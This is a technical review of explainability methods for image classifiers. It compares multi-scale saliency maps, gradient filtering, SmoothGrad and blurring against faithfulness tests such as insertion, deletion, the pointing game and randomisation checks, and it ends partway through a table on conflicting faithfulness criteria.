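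Keeping the scales separate makes the map harder to read, because each scale has its own panels for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. What the panels represent also depends on the wavelet, since Haar wavelets emphasise sharp edges while the smoother Daubechies wavelets bring out textures. A plain wavelet gradient takes one backward pass, but averaging over noise or integrating along a path takes many. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) avoids gradients by masking parts of the image and fitting wavelets to the changes in the score. This takes 1,024 forward passes for a 224-pixel image.

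### Combining layers from a single pass

A convolutional network already computes features on grids of several sizes each time it classifies an image, five in a ResNet-50. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland, 2019) makes one map from the last layer on each grid. A position scores highly if its responses are strong on average and vary between channels. The method then rescales the maps' values, enlarges the maps to the size of the image and takes a weighted average.

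This needs only the forward pass that classifies the image. However, unless the map is combined with a CAM, it is the same for every class, so it shows where the network responds strongly but not which of those responses support the prediction.

SVD-Fusion CAM, the method of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, uses the gradients of one class score. It works as follows:

1. At each chosen layer, arrange the gradients in a table with a row for every grid cell and a column for every channel.
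2. Use the SVD to keep only the strongest one to three patterns in the table.
3. Multiply the result by the layer's responses, add up the channels and set negative values to zero.
4. Rescale each layer's map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it and take a weighted average.

The second step makes the map more concentrated but loses some of the gradient's detail. The strongest pattern holds only 30 to 35 per cent of the gradient's energy, the sum of its squared values, and the first five hold 63 to 69 per cent. Yet the simplified gradient locates objects better than the full gradient in HiResCAM.

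#### Choosing layers by the size of the target

The number of cells that a target covers determines which layers are useful. If the target fills a share ρ of the image and the grid has H by W cells, that number is

n = ρ H W

Pituitary tumours filled 1.41 per cent of the brain scans on average. They covered only 0.90 cells of the last layer's 8 by 8 grid, so no choice of channel weights could locate them precisely. They covered 12.7 cells of an earlier layer's 30 by 30 grid. Adding the earlier layer raised pointing game accuracy for these tumours from 7.3 to 27.7 per cent.

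The threshold of about four cells assumes a target two cells wide and two high. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a target of this size always contains the centre of a cell, where the enlarged map can peak, but a target one cell wide and high already does. A better justification for four is that the target then always fills at least one whole cell, wherever it falls on the grid. Their measurements fit the estimate. On PASCAL VOC, fusion reduced overlap and the share of the map inside the object for larger objects and increased both for smaller ones, with the change occurring between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

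Merging layers isn't useful in itself. The table gives pointing game accuracy in per cent for a method with one weight per channel and for SVD-Fusion CAM, which has a separate weight for each cell:

| Weights | Layers | Brain scans | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | Last only | 20.5 | 90.0 |
| One per channel | Two merged | 18.7 | 90.5 |
| One per cell | Last only | 25.8 | 91.2 |
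| One per cell | Two merged | 43.3 | 94.7 |

Adding the finer layer made the brain maps worse when each channel had only one weight. A finer grid helps only if the weights can separate relevant cells from irrelevant ones.

Fusion greatly improved the pointing game score but brought almost no measured gain in faithfulness, which was tested on 180 images from each collection. On the brain scans, insertion rose only from 0.845 to 0.847, while deletion got worse, from 0.453 to 0.510. On VOC, both scores improved by 0.01 or less. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the worse deletion score to the merged map's fine structure, which causes scattered pixels to be removed, and to the unnatural look of altered scans.

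The method's main advantage is its short running time, 944 milliseconds per image compared with 916 for Grad-CAM. Getting a 30 by 30 grid from the last layer instead would require an image 3.75 times as wide and high, with about 14 times as many pixels.

Unlike resized copies, the layers all respond to the same image and contribute to the same prediction. But rescaling each layer's map discards its original magnitude, so the merged scores don't add up to the change in output. Earlier layers have finer grids, but they detect simpler features. Enlarging the image gives a finer grid without using an earlier layer, but it changes the input being explained.

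## How much of the effect ordinary smoothing produces

SESS with 12 sizes took more than a hundred times as long as Grad-CAM alone, while blurring a finished saliency map takes almost no time. If blurring gives the same improvement, the extra sizes are not worth computing.

A combined map is partly a blurred map because of interpolation and averaging. Fine detail requires many cycles between high and low values across the image. Each cycle needs at least one high value and one low value, so a 7 by 7 grid can carry at most 3.5 cycles even after stretching, compared with 112 for a gradient map of 224 by 224 pixels. Averaging a full-size gradient map with one from a half-size copy, which carries at most 56 cycles, roughly halves the detail above that limit, as in the four-pixel example. The coarse pattern that both maps share stays at full strength.

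The other reason is that the maps disagree in their fine detail. If the fine detail in four maps is unrelated, averaging halves its strength. But averaging keeps any fine detail that appears in the same place at every size, whereas a blur removes it. Combining sizes can therefore do better than blurring only if such detail exists, or if the other sizes correct the coarse pattern.

### Where the fine detail in gradients comes from

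*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of plain smoothing at a single size. Muzellec and her colleagues computed maps for 1,000 images with many attribution methods and applied a Fourier transform, which expresses each map as a sum of waves. They averaged the strength of the waves over all directions at each frequency and fitted a straight line to the resulting curve. A steep downward slope means the map has little fine detail.

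Gradient-based maps had more power at high frequencies than maps from methods that hide parts of the image, and Grad-CAM fell in between. The gradient-based methods also tended to score lower on faithfulness (the insertion score minus the deletion score). This correlation alone is weak evidence that fine detail lowers faithfulness. RISE maps are smooth because the method uses smooth masks, and occlusion, which also hides parts of the image, scored 0.20 on a ResNet-50, below the 0.31 of Guided Backpropagation, a gradient-based method.

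They traced much of the fine detail to max-pooling. Suppose the derivative arriving at a 2 by 2 block is 4. Max-pooling passes all of it back to the largest response and nothing to the other three, while average-pooling passes 1 to each. Across the whole grid, max-pooling produces a checkerboard-like pattern. In a ResNet-50, the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step and was much lower in a version with average-pooling. An untrained ResNet-50 had a similar profile to the trained one, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training.

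The step between neighbouring blocks also matters. In a VGG16, moving the pooling window one position at a time produced less fine detail than moving it two, but increasing the step to four made little further difference.

Convolutions that skip positions have the same effect. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 2 by 2 kernel with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time. Each pixel is multiplied by only one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in each 2 by 2 block and 1 at the other three, even if the image is uniform.

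Herdt and his co-authors also removed the source of the pattern by replacing most of the skipping convolutions with ordinary ones and a bilinear shrinking step. They trained the replacements to imitate the originals. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.15 to 76.05 per cent, and maps computed in its hidden layers became smoother. But averaged over their ImageNet networks, the insertion score improved by only 2.1 per cent, while the deletion score got 11.8 per cent worse. They suggest that the original network may rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours, because the skipping gives those pixels more weight. If so, part of the checkerboard correctly describes the model.

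### Whether the fine detail is noise

Muzellec and colleagues tested how much information the fine detail contains by using the gradient to predict the class score after a small change ε to the image:

S(x + ε) ≈ S(x) + ε · ∇S(x)

They removed more and more of the high frequencies from the gradient and measured the prediction error. It stayed close to the error for the full gradient even under the strongest filter. Gradients made of zeros, shuffled values or random noise gave much larger errors. From this, they concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise.

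This conclusion depends on how the image is changed. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have derivatives of 5 and −3, and a filter replaces both with their average, 1. If both pixels brighten by 0.1, the full and filtered gradients both predict a rise of 0.2. If only the second brightens, the full gradient correctly predicts a fall of 0.3, but the filtered one predicts a rise of 0.1. A filtered gradient predicts the effect of changes that contain only low frequencies exactly as well as the original, so the test can reveal a loss from filtering only if the changes include fine detail.

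Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue the opposite, that the fine detail comes from sharp transitions in the network's own function. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how smoothly the ReLU bends at zero. On three image datasets, smoother bends gave gradients with less fine detail, so the detail follows from how the network responds to its input.

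One measure of a map's fine detail multiplies the map's power at each frequency by that frequency and adds up the results. The difference between the original map and a smoothed one is called the explanation gap. It measures how much detail the smoothing removed, but not whether the model's prediction depended on that detail.

The two positions are compatible. A max-pooling layer ignores small changes to all but the largest response, so the checkerboard accurately shows how the score reacts to tiny changes. It may still be a poor guide to what would happen if a whole patch of the image disappeared. Removing the checkerboard makes sense when the goal is to find which region mattered, but not when it is to explain why altering a few pixels changed the answer.

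### The gains from filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, removes high frequencies from the gradient before an attribution method uses it. The cut-off ranges from 224, which leaves the gradient unfiltered, down to almost zero. For each combination of network and method, they tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and kept the one with the highest average faithfulness score. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) points out that every image then gets the same cut-off, regardless of how much its fine detail matters.

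In the paper's illustration, the best cut-off for one method was 10, and at 5 the map became too diffuse. A row of 224 pixels can represent at most 112 cycles, so the cut-off scale presumably counts both positive and negative frequencies. If so, a cut-off of 10 leaves about as much detail as a 10 by 10 grid can hold, which is hardly more than a class activation map has.

The table shows faithfulness scores on a second set of 1,280 photographs, first without the filter and then with it. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, VarGrad takes their variance, and SquareGrad takes their mean square.

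| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.18 / 0.28 | −0.01 / 0.06 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 / 0.35 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.10 |
| Input times gradient | 0.20 / 0.26 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 / 0.31 | 0.11 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 / 0.37 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.11 / 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 / 0.35 | −0.09 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
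| SquareGrad | 0.36 / 0.36 | −0.02 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 0.17 |

The average gain from filtering is about 0.06 for ResNet-50, 0.05 for the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and 0.02 for the transformer, which has no max-pooling. On ResNet-50, filtered SmoothGrad beat Grad-CAM (0.31) and was second only to RISE (0.41). It took 48 seconds per 100 images, compared with 626 for RISE. But filtering barely changed the scores of VarGrad and SquareGrad on ResNet-50, and it lowered the score of integrated gradients on ConvNeXt.

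Nearly all the improvement seems to come from the insertion score. Muzellec and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 test, replacing the removed pixels with random noise, and reported insertion and deletion scores separately. One method's figures are inconsistent. Of the other six, five improved on insertion and only one on deletion. For the input gradient, insertion rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while deletion got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. SESS had the same effect on Guided Backpropagation.

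On μ-Fidelity, the filter made hardly any difference. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure, since random scattered pixels scored 0.31 on it and random smooth blobs only 0.14. The same random maps scored 0.04 and −0.02 on insertion minus deletion, so smoothness alone does not raise that score. But a blob in a random place usually misses the object, so this check can't show whether smoothness raises the score of a map that is already roughly in the right place.

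### Why smoothing can help, and why tuning it is risky

Blurring a map can make it more faithful because the usual tests change many pixels at once. For example, input times gradient multiplies each pixel by its derivative, and in a ReLU network the results add up to the class score, apart from the bias terms. If these contributions alternate between 3 and −3 in one region and between 5 and −3 in another, both regions look important when judged by their highest values. Averaging neighbours gives 0 for the first region and 1 for the second, which is a better summary because the contributions in the first region cancel out.

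The size of the gain is harder to trust, because FORGrad chooses its cut-off by maximising the same score that Muzellec and colleagues report. No filtering is one of the options, so the chosen cut-off can't lower the average score on the photographs used for tuning. Testing on other photographs guards against a cut-off that suits only the tuning photographs, but it doesn't help if the score is biased towards certain kinds of map, because the bias would be the same on any photographs. The best cut-off for μ-Fidelity was often different, so the procedure finds the best setting for a particular measure, which may not be the one that separates noise from information.

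Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, take this kind of tuning to its limit by training a network to produce maps that maximise the area under the insertion curve. The maps also do well on measures the network was not trained to optimise and pass the randomisation check, so optimising a score need not make a map worse. But a high score is not independent evidence of faithfulness if the method was optimised for that score. For FORGrad, the most independent evidence is stability. On ResNet-50, the filter reduced the input gradient's sensitivity to small changes in the image from 0.67 to 0.53, although it made integrated gradients slightly more sensitive.

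### Blurring the finished map

Muzellec and colleagues also tried filtering the finished maps instead of the gradient. On ResNet-50, this raised faithfulness by about 0.03 on average, more than half the gain from filtering the gradient. For the input gradient, both approaches gave 0.28. For integrated gradients, filtering the finished map gave 0.26, compared with 0.31 for filtering the gradient.

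In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele blurred finished maps without tuning the blur to a faithfulness score. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, using photographs that the classifier had each recognised with at least 99 per cent confidence. They then computed a map for one of the classes and measured the share of the map's positive values that fell on that class's photograph. This share is 1 for perfect localisation and 0.25 for an even map.

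One study blurred saliency maps for image grids of 448 by 448 pixels, using Gaussian filters up to 257 pixels wide with a standard deviation of a quarter of the filter's width. On VGG11, blurring greatly improved both integrated gradients and input times gradient, and wider filters helped more. With the widest filter, integrated gradients outperformed Grad-CAM.

Part of this gain arises because the test counts only positive values. In the earlier example, the contribution of 3 counts against the map before the blur, but the blur cancels it with the −3. If the contributions of 5 and −3 lie on the right photograph, its share rises from 5/8 to 1. The cancellation is informative, but blurring may raise this score more than it would raise one that included negative values.

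On ResNet-18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not input times gradient. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, a step that centres each channel's responses around zero. The sign of a response then no longer indicates whether it supports the class, and much of the evidence moves into the bias terms, which input times gradient leaves out. They checked this on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, and blurring stopped helping there too. Integrated gradients may avoid this problem because completeness also covers any effect of the biases.

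An extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found the same pattern on larger networks. It also compared the localisation scores of the blurred maps with those of Grad-CAM, image by image. The table gives the rank correlation for each filter width, in pixels.

| Method and network | No blur | 9 | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
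| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Input times gradient, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input times gradient, ResNet-152 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The agreement peaks at filters of 65 and 129 pixels. Their standard deviations, about 16 and 32 pixels, match the spacing of the last grid in VGG19 and ResNet-152 respectively. Much of the apparent difference between gradient maps and Grad-CAM on VGG19 may therefore be a difference in resolution.

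In a second test, Rao and colleagues gave each of the four photographs its own classification layers and cut all connections to the others, so any importance assigned to another photograph had to be wrong. Integrated gradients were essentially perfect without blurring and slightly worse with it, because blurring spread importance across the borders. When the blur has a standard deviation of 32 pixels, a point 32 pixels inside the border loses about 15 per cent of its value to the neighbouring photograph. This directly reduces faithfulness, but the loss is small compared with the gain in localisation.

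### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad removes speckle in a different way. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

M(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ)

SmoothGrad averages a classifier's gradients over noisy copies of an image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses typical settings, with 50 copies and noise whose standard deviation is 10 per cent of the pixel range. The averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a classifier that averages its scores over the same copies. Like combining maps from several image sizes, SmoothGrad therefore explains an averaged model instead of the original one.

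A score with a small ripple shows why this works. Suppose the score depends on one pixel's brightness b as

S = b + 0.02 sin(100b)

The ripple changes the score by at most 0.02, but the slope is 1 + 2 cos(100b), which varies between −1 and 3. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 shrinks the ripple's part of the slope to about 1 per cent of its original size, leaving a slope between 0.98 and 1.02. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and averaging over altered inputs suppresses them. It also proves that changing the amount of noise can reverse the ranking of pixels in maps made from squared gradients.

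The frequencies here describe how the score varies as pixel values change, not how the map varies across the image. As Wróbel and colleagues note for DAVE, averaging over Gaussian noise is a blur in the space of possible inputs. It does not mix the map's values at neighbouring pixels, so a thin line that matters in every noisy copy stays thin, whereas an ordinary blur would widen it.

Rao and colleagues found that ordinary blurring localised better than SmoothGrad in the grid test for integrated gradients on both VGG11 and ResNet-18, and for input times gradient on VGG11. They used 15 copies per image for SmoothGrad and its best noise level between 1 and 30 per cent.

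Noise averaging and filtering also complement each other. In Muzellec and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, noise averaging raised the input gradient's faithfulness from 0.18 to 0.23, filtering raised it to 0.28, and both together raised it to 0.37. The combined gain of 0.19 is larger than the sum of the separate gains, 0.15, so averaging over copies evidently has an effect that a blur doesn't, and averaging over sizes might too.

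### Smoothing inside the network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, moved the blur into the classifier. They added a block near the start of the network that blurs each channel, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original ones. They then used adversarial training and compared the input gradients of three versions of each network:

| Images and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
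|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, faithfulness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette, instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
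| ImageNette, faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Sparsity is higher when a few pixels hold most of the map's total. Instability compares changes in the map with changes in the network's outputs. Faithfulness measures how quickly accuracy falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed.

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable by this measure. Adding the blur recovered some of the stability and kept nearly all the sparsity, although the gain in stability was negligible on CIFAR-10. Faithfulness improved slightly for input gradients, but for integrated gradients it fell on two of the three datasets. The classifier's accuracy also fell. On ImageNette, it was 96.3 per cent with ordinary training, 70.8 with adversarial training and 66.6 with the added blur.

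People's preference for smooth maps is much clearer than any gain in faithfulness. In a study of 65 graduate students, 58 per cent found the map from the blurred network easiest to understand, 27 per cent chose the map from adversarial training alone, and 15 per cent chose the map from ordinary training. The students also trusted the blurred network's classifications slightly more than those of the unblurred adversarial network, rating them 3.14 out of 5 on average against 3.08.

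### The equal-blur control

A multi-scale method needs a comparison with a single-size map that has been blurred to the same frequency content. For gradient maps, the control could work as follows:

1. Compute the combined map and the single-size map for a large set of images.
2. Measure the average strength of each frequency in both kinds of map, as Muzellec and colleagues did.
3. Multiply each frequency in the single-size map by the ratio of the two strengths. If waves of 20 cycles have a strength of 8 in the single-size map and 2 in the combined map, multiply them by 0.25.
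4. Run the same tests on both maps, with the same images.

After matching, the combined map and the blurred map from the original size have equal amounts of coarse and fine detail on average, and differ only in where that detail lies. If the combined map scores higher, the other sizes have contributed information, whereas equal scores mean a blur would have been enough. If the method ends with a blur, as SESS does, both maps should have that blur applied before matching. A third map, averaged over the same number of noisy copies at the original size, would show whether the benefit comes from using different sizes or from averaging in general.

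Class activation maps need a different control, because blurring a 7 by 7 map cannot give it the finer grid that an enlarged copy of the image produces. The control should be the map from the largest copy alone, blurred until its frequency content matches that of the combined map. Comparing the two would separate the benefit of combining sizes from that of the finer grid.

No published study appears to run this control on a multi-scale method. The closest comparison is between separate papers, for Guided Backpropagation on a ResNet-50. SESS raised insertion minus deletion by 4.2 points on a scale of 100. FORGrad raised it by about 4 points at a single size, and filtering the finished map raised it by about 2. The networks and test settings differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but smoothing could plausibly explain most of this gain from SESS. Smoothing is less likely to explain the gains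 for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth. SESS raised Grad-CAM's score by only 1.3 points on the same measure, but by nearly 10 in the pointing game on COCO.

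## Whether the tests can tell a faithful map from a smooth one

Comparing maps at equal blur is useful only if the tests used to score them don't favour smooth maps. Several of the usual tests do, at least in some conditions, while a few penalise them.

### Pointing at objects and covering them

Blurring can raise a map's overlap with the object mask, measured by intersection over union (IoU), while making the map less faithful to the classifier. Suppose a dog fills 400 pixels and the classifier relies only on its head, which fills 80. A map that marks exactly the head has an IoU of 80 / 400, or 0.2. If blurring spreads the map over 300 pixels, 240 of them on the dog, the IoU rises to 240 / 460, or 0.52. Yet most of the pixels marked by the blurred map have no effect on the prediction.

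The pointing game uses only the highest point of a map, so coverage doesn't count toward the score. Blurring still affects the result, because it moves the peak from a single extreme pixel to where high values are densest. In a speckled map, that location is more likely than that pixel to be on an object.

A map can also highlight objects without explaining the class. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, tested this with VGG16 on PASCAL VOC photographs that contain objects of several classes. They altered Grad-CAM by taking absolute values before adding up the channels, then summed the altered maps over all layers, which combines scales from a single pass. They also devised a restricted pointing game, in which the map for the highest-scoring class is used to locate the objects of every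 class in the photograph. If a method's maps differ between classes, its accuracy should fall sharply in this version. The last column gives the rank correlation between edge patterns in the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes.

| Map | Pointing game (%) | Restricted version (%) | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.1 | 48.9 | 0.03 |
| Absolute values, last layer | 60.4 | 58.1 | 0.69 |
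| Absolute values, all layers summed | 58.1 | 56.2 | 0.92 |
| Input gradient | 52.7 | 45.1 | 0.44 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 48.7 | 47.5 | 0.99 |

The map summed over all layers barely changes with the class, yet it beats the input gradient by more than 5 points in the ordinary game. In the restricted version of the game, Grad-CAM loses 25 points and the summed map loses 2. CAMERAS sets negative values to zero only after adding up the channels, so it avoids this fault. UCAG's tests included Grad-CAM++, which discards negative gradients earlier. The Grad-CAM++ maps for the two classes had a correlation of 0.37.

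### How the order of pixels affects insertion and deletion

Two maps can mark the same pixels and still get different insertion and deletion scores. Suppose a classifier's score depends on a dog's eye and nose, each four pixels in size. Each feature adds 0.5 to the score if all four of its pixels are visible, and nothing otherwise. The eight pixels are equally important, so any order among them is correct. A compact map might rank all the eye pixels before the nose pixels, while a scattered one might alternate between the two. These are the average scores over the eight steps:

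| Order of pixels | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Alternating | 0.188 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

The compact order does better on insertion because it completes the eye after four steps, while the scattered order does better on deletion because it damages both features within two steps. If one visible pixel were enough for each feature, the scattered order would do better on insertion and the compact order on deletion.

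Real results show a similar opposition between insertion and deletion. Applying SESS to Guided Backpropagation improved insertion and made deletion slightly worse, as did filtering the input gradient. *EvalAttAI* (2023) also describes good deletion scores alongside bad insertion scores, and the reverse. In the earlier example, subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect of order, so there is good reason to report the difference, as *Poly-CAM* (2022) does. For both SESS and the filter, insertion improved by much more than deletion worsened, so order alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But a real network combines pixels less regularly than the example does, and the cancellation may be far from exact.

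### Unnatural images and replacement values

Both tests also give the classifier images unlike any it was trained on, so its score may fall because the image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the replacement value matters, using a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They deleted patches in four ways. The first two replaced patches with very dark or very bright values, ten standard deviations from the mean and outside the range of the test scans. The third used each scan's minimum value, and the fourth removed the patches from the transformer's attention computation so that they had no influence. The table gives deletion scores, for which lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout is a transformer method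 that combines attention weights with gradients.

| Map | Very dark | Scan's minimum | Very bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With very dark patches, a random map scores almost as well as the best method and slightly better than HiResCAM, presumably because the patches damage the prediction wherever they fall. With attention masking, the random map is clearly the worst. The two leading methods swap ranks between columns, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the swap matters less than how close the random map comes to the best method with dark patches.

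The study covers one model with an accuracy of only 57 per cent, and attention masking isn't available for a ResNet. Still, it suggests including a random map as a precaution in any comparison of combined and blurred maps. If the random map scores nearly as well as the other maps, the test can't be used to choose between them.

A map's appearance was a poor predictor of its score. In scans without a lesion, the maps from Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout looked noticeably different but scored about equally well.

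### Tests that resemble the method

A method can score better if it alters images the way the test does. Blur Integrated Gradients had the best insertion and deletion scores among the ten existing methods that Martino and Tschiatschek compared with their own, FRInGe. They suggest that its path from a blurred image to a sharp one may suit a test that also uses blur. On a ResNet-18, Blur Integrated Gradients scored 0.563 on insertion, against 0.492 for FRInGe. On a version of the test that also accounts for the size of the map's values, FRInGe led by 0.597 to 0.577.

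*Believe The HiPe* (2021) describes a method that hides large regions of an image first and then smaller ones. The method had the best insertion scores in the paper's comparison. Its developers expected this because both the method and the test work by altering the image. Maps from shrunken copies could benefit in a similar way, because shrinking removes fine detail and so does the blur from which the insertion test starts.

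Martino and Tschiatschek also removed the parts of FRInGe that keep its path spatially smooth. The maps became sparser, and the insertion scores fell on all six networks. This could mean that smoothness makes the maps more faithful, that the insertion test favors smooth maps, or both. They had tuned FRInGe on an objective that included insertion and deletion.

Some tests may favour scattered maps instead. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) scored maps for a ViT-B/16 in two ways. The first removes pixels from the least to the most important and averages the class probability along the way. The second keeps only the top 10 per cent of pixels and fills in the rest from their neighbours, with some noise. A higher score is better on both.

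| Method | Gradual removal | Top 10 per cent kept |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 14.3 |

Extremal Perturbations looks for a smooth mask of a fixed area that keeps the class score high. It does slightly better than integrated gradients on the first test and much worse on the second. The second result may be partly due to how that test fills gaps. If the kept pixels are spread evenly across a 224-pixel image, they are about three pixels apart, and filling the gaps recovers the whole picture with about as much detail as a 71-pixel image. If they form a compact patch, the rest of the picture can't be recovered. But scattered pixels aren't enough for a good result, since SmoothGrad's maps are also fairly scattered and it did worst.

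The same work shows that a map's sparseness can affect its score. Trędowicz and colleagues' method, SEAMS, searches for a small mask that preserves the model's output. Lengthening the search from 50 to 500 steps improved the gradual-removal score from 64.9 to 68.3 but lowered the score that uses the top 10 per cent of pixels, from 79.6 to 73.1. The longer search gives a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels, so more of the top 10 per cent is chosen arbitrarily.

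### What the randomisation check establishes

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate their weight-randomisation check with the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient map is (w₁, w₂). New weights give a new map, so the gradient passes. But a map with the values swapped, (w₂, w₁), would also pass, even though it gives each input the other's importance. So would a Grad-CAM map flipped from left to right. Passing the check therefore shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it puts importance in the right place.

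The check is also little help in ranking the methods that pass it. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method tested on a set of synthetic images passed.

Randomisation tests may even put smooth maps at a disadvantage. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) gives two reasons. A method whose maps contain random noise can score well because the noise differs before and after randomisation. Randomising a network from the output downwards also leaves some statistics of its responses almost unchanged, so we should expect a map with little noise to keep some of its form. Combining maps from several image sizes reduces noise, so a combined map might change less than a single gradient map without being less faithful.

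Coarse maps are also more likely to resemble each other by chance. The correlation between two unrelated maps typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, where n is the number of independent values. That is 0.14 for the 49 values of a class activation map and 0.004 for the 50,176 pixels of a map of random noise. A comparison on one image is therefore weak evidence about a coarse map, but averaging over many images solves this.

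The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original check, passed this one, as did the ordinary gradient. The choice of similarity measure can matter too. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that a numerical measure showed a change between maps that looked very similar in some of the original experiments.

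The check is still good at detecting maps that mostly trace the image. In Khakzar and colleagues' experiments, the map summed over all layers with absolute values was the least sensitive to randomisation. Adding up scales had made this existing fault worse.

### Tests with known answers

The two-object pictures also come close to a test with a known answer. One network learned to name the shape in each picture, and its maps highlighted the shape. Another learned to name the digit in the same pictures, and its maps highlighted the digit. This is direct evidence that the maps highlighted the relevant object, though it can't show whether they ranked the pixels within that object correctly.

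Rao and colleagues cut the connections between photographs in a grid, so that only one photograph could affect the output of a real network. Methods that pass a signal back to the pixels scored almost perfectly on this grid, although they did badly at the input layer in the ordinary grid. Most class activation methods scored lower at the last layer with the connections cut than in the ordinary grid. The grid contained two photographs of the same class, and these methods marked both because they apply a single weight per channel across the whole image.

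Ranking the methods by the ordinary grid would therefore have put them in nearly the wrong order for this purpose. But the test is easy for gradients, because a pixel with no connection to the output always has a gradient of zero. The test detects importance assigned to pixels that can't affect the output, but it doesn't measure how a method divides importance among the rest.

Tests with known answers are valuable because most measures can only compare methods with each other. *XAI-Units* (2025), which proposes small tests of this kind, points out that the usual measures give only a rough indication of relative quality because the true attributions are unknown.

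None of these experiments included maps combined over image sizes. An experiment that did could plant cues of known size. In one set of pictures, the class would depend on stripes one pixel wide, which disappear when the picture shrinks to half size. In another, it would depend on a gradual change of brightness across the picture. One could then retrain the same network on each set and compare the combined map with a blurred single-size map, to see whether the extra sizes improve the map for coarse cues and how much they worsen it for fine ones.

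### When faithfulness criteria disagree

Even tests without technical faults can disagree, because they define faithfulness differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight criteria in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the map's favour, and how to combine the results.

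The eight criteria fall into three groups. Some, such as infidelity, require the map's values to predict changes in the score. Others, such as deletion, require the score to fall when the highest-ranked features are removed. The rest, which include insertion, require either that the highest-ranked features be enough on their own to produce the score or that changes to the other features not affect it.

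Shanklin and colleagues prove that three of the criteria can contradict each other, using a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps:

| Map | Two highest features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Loss if only those two remain (lower is better) | Loss if those two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
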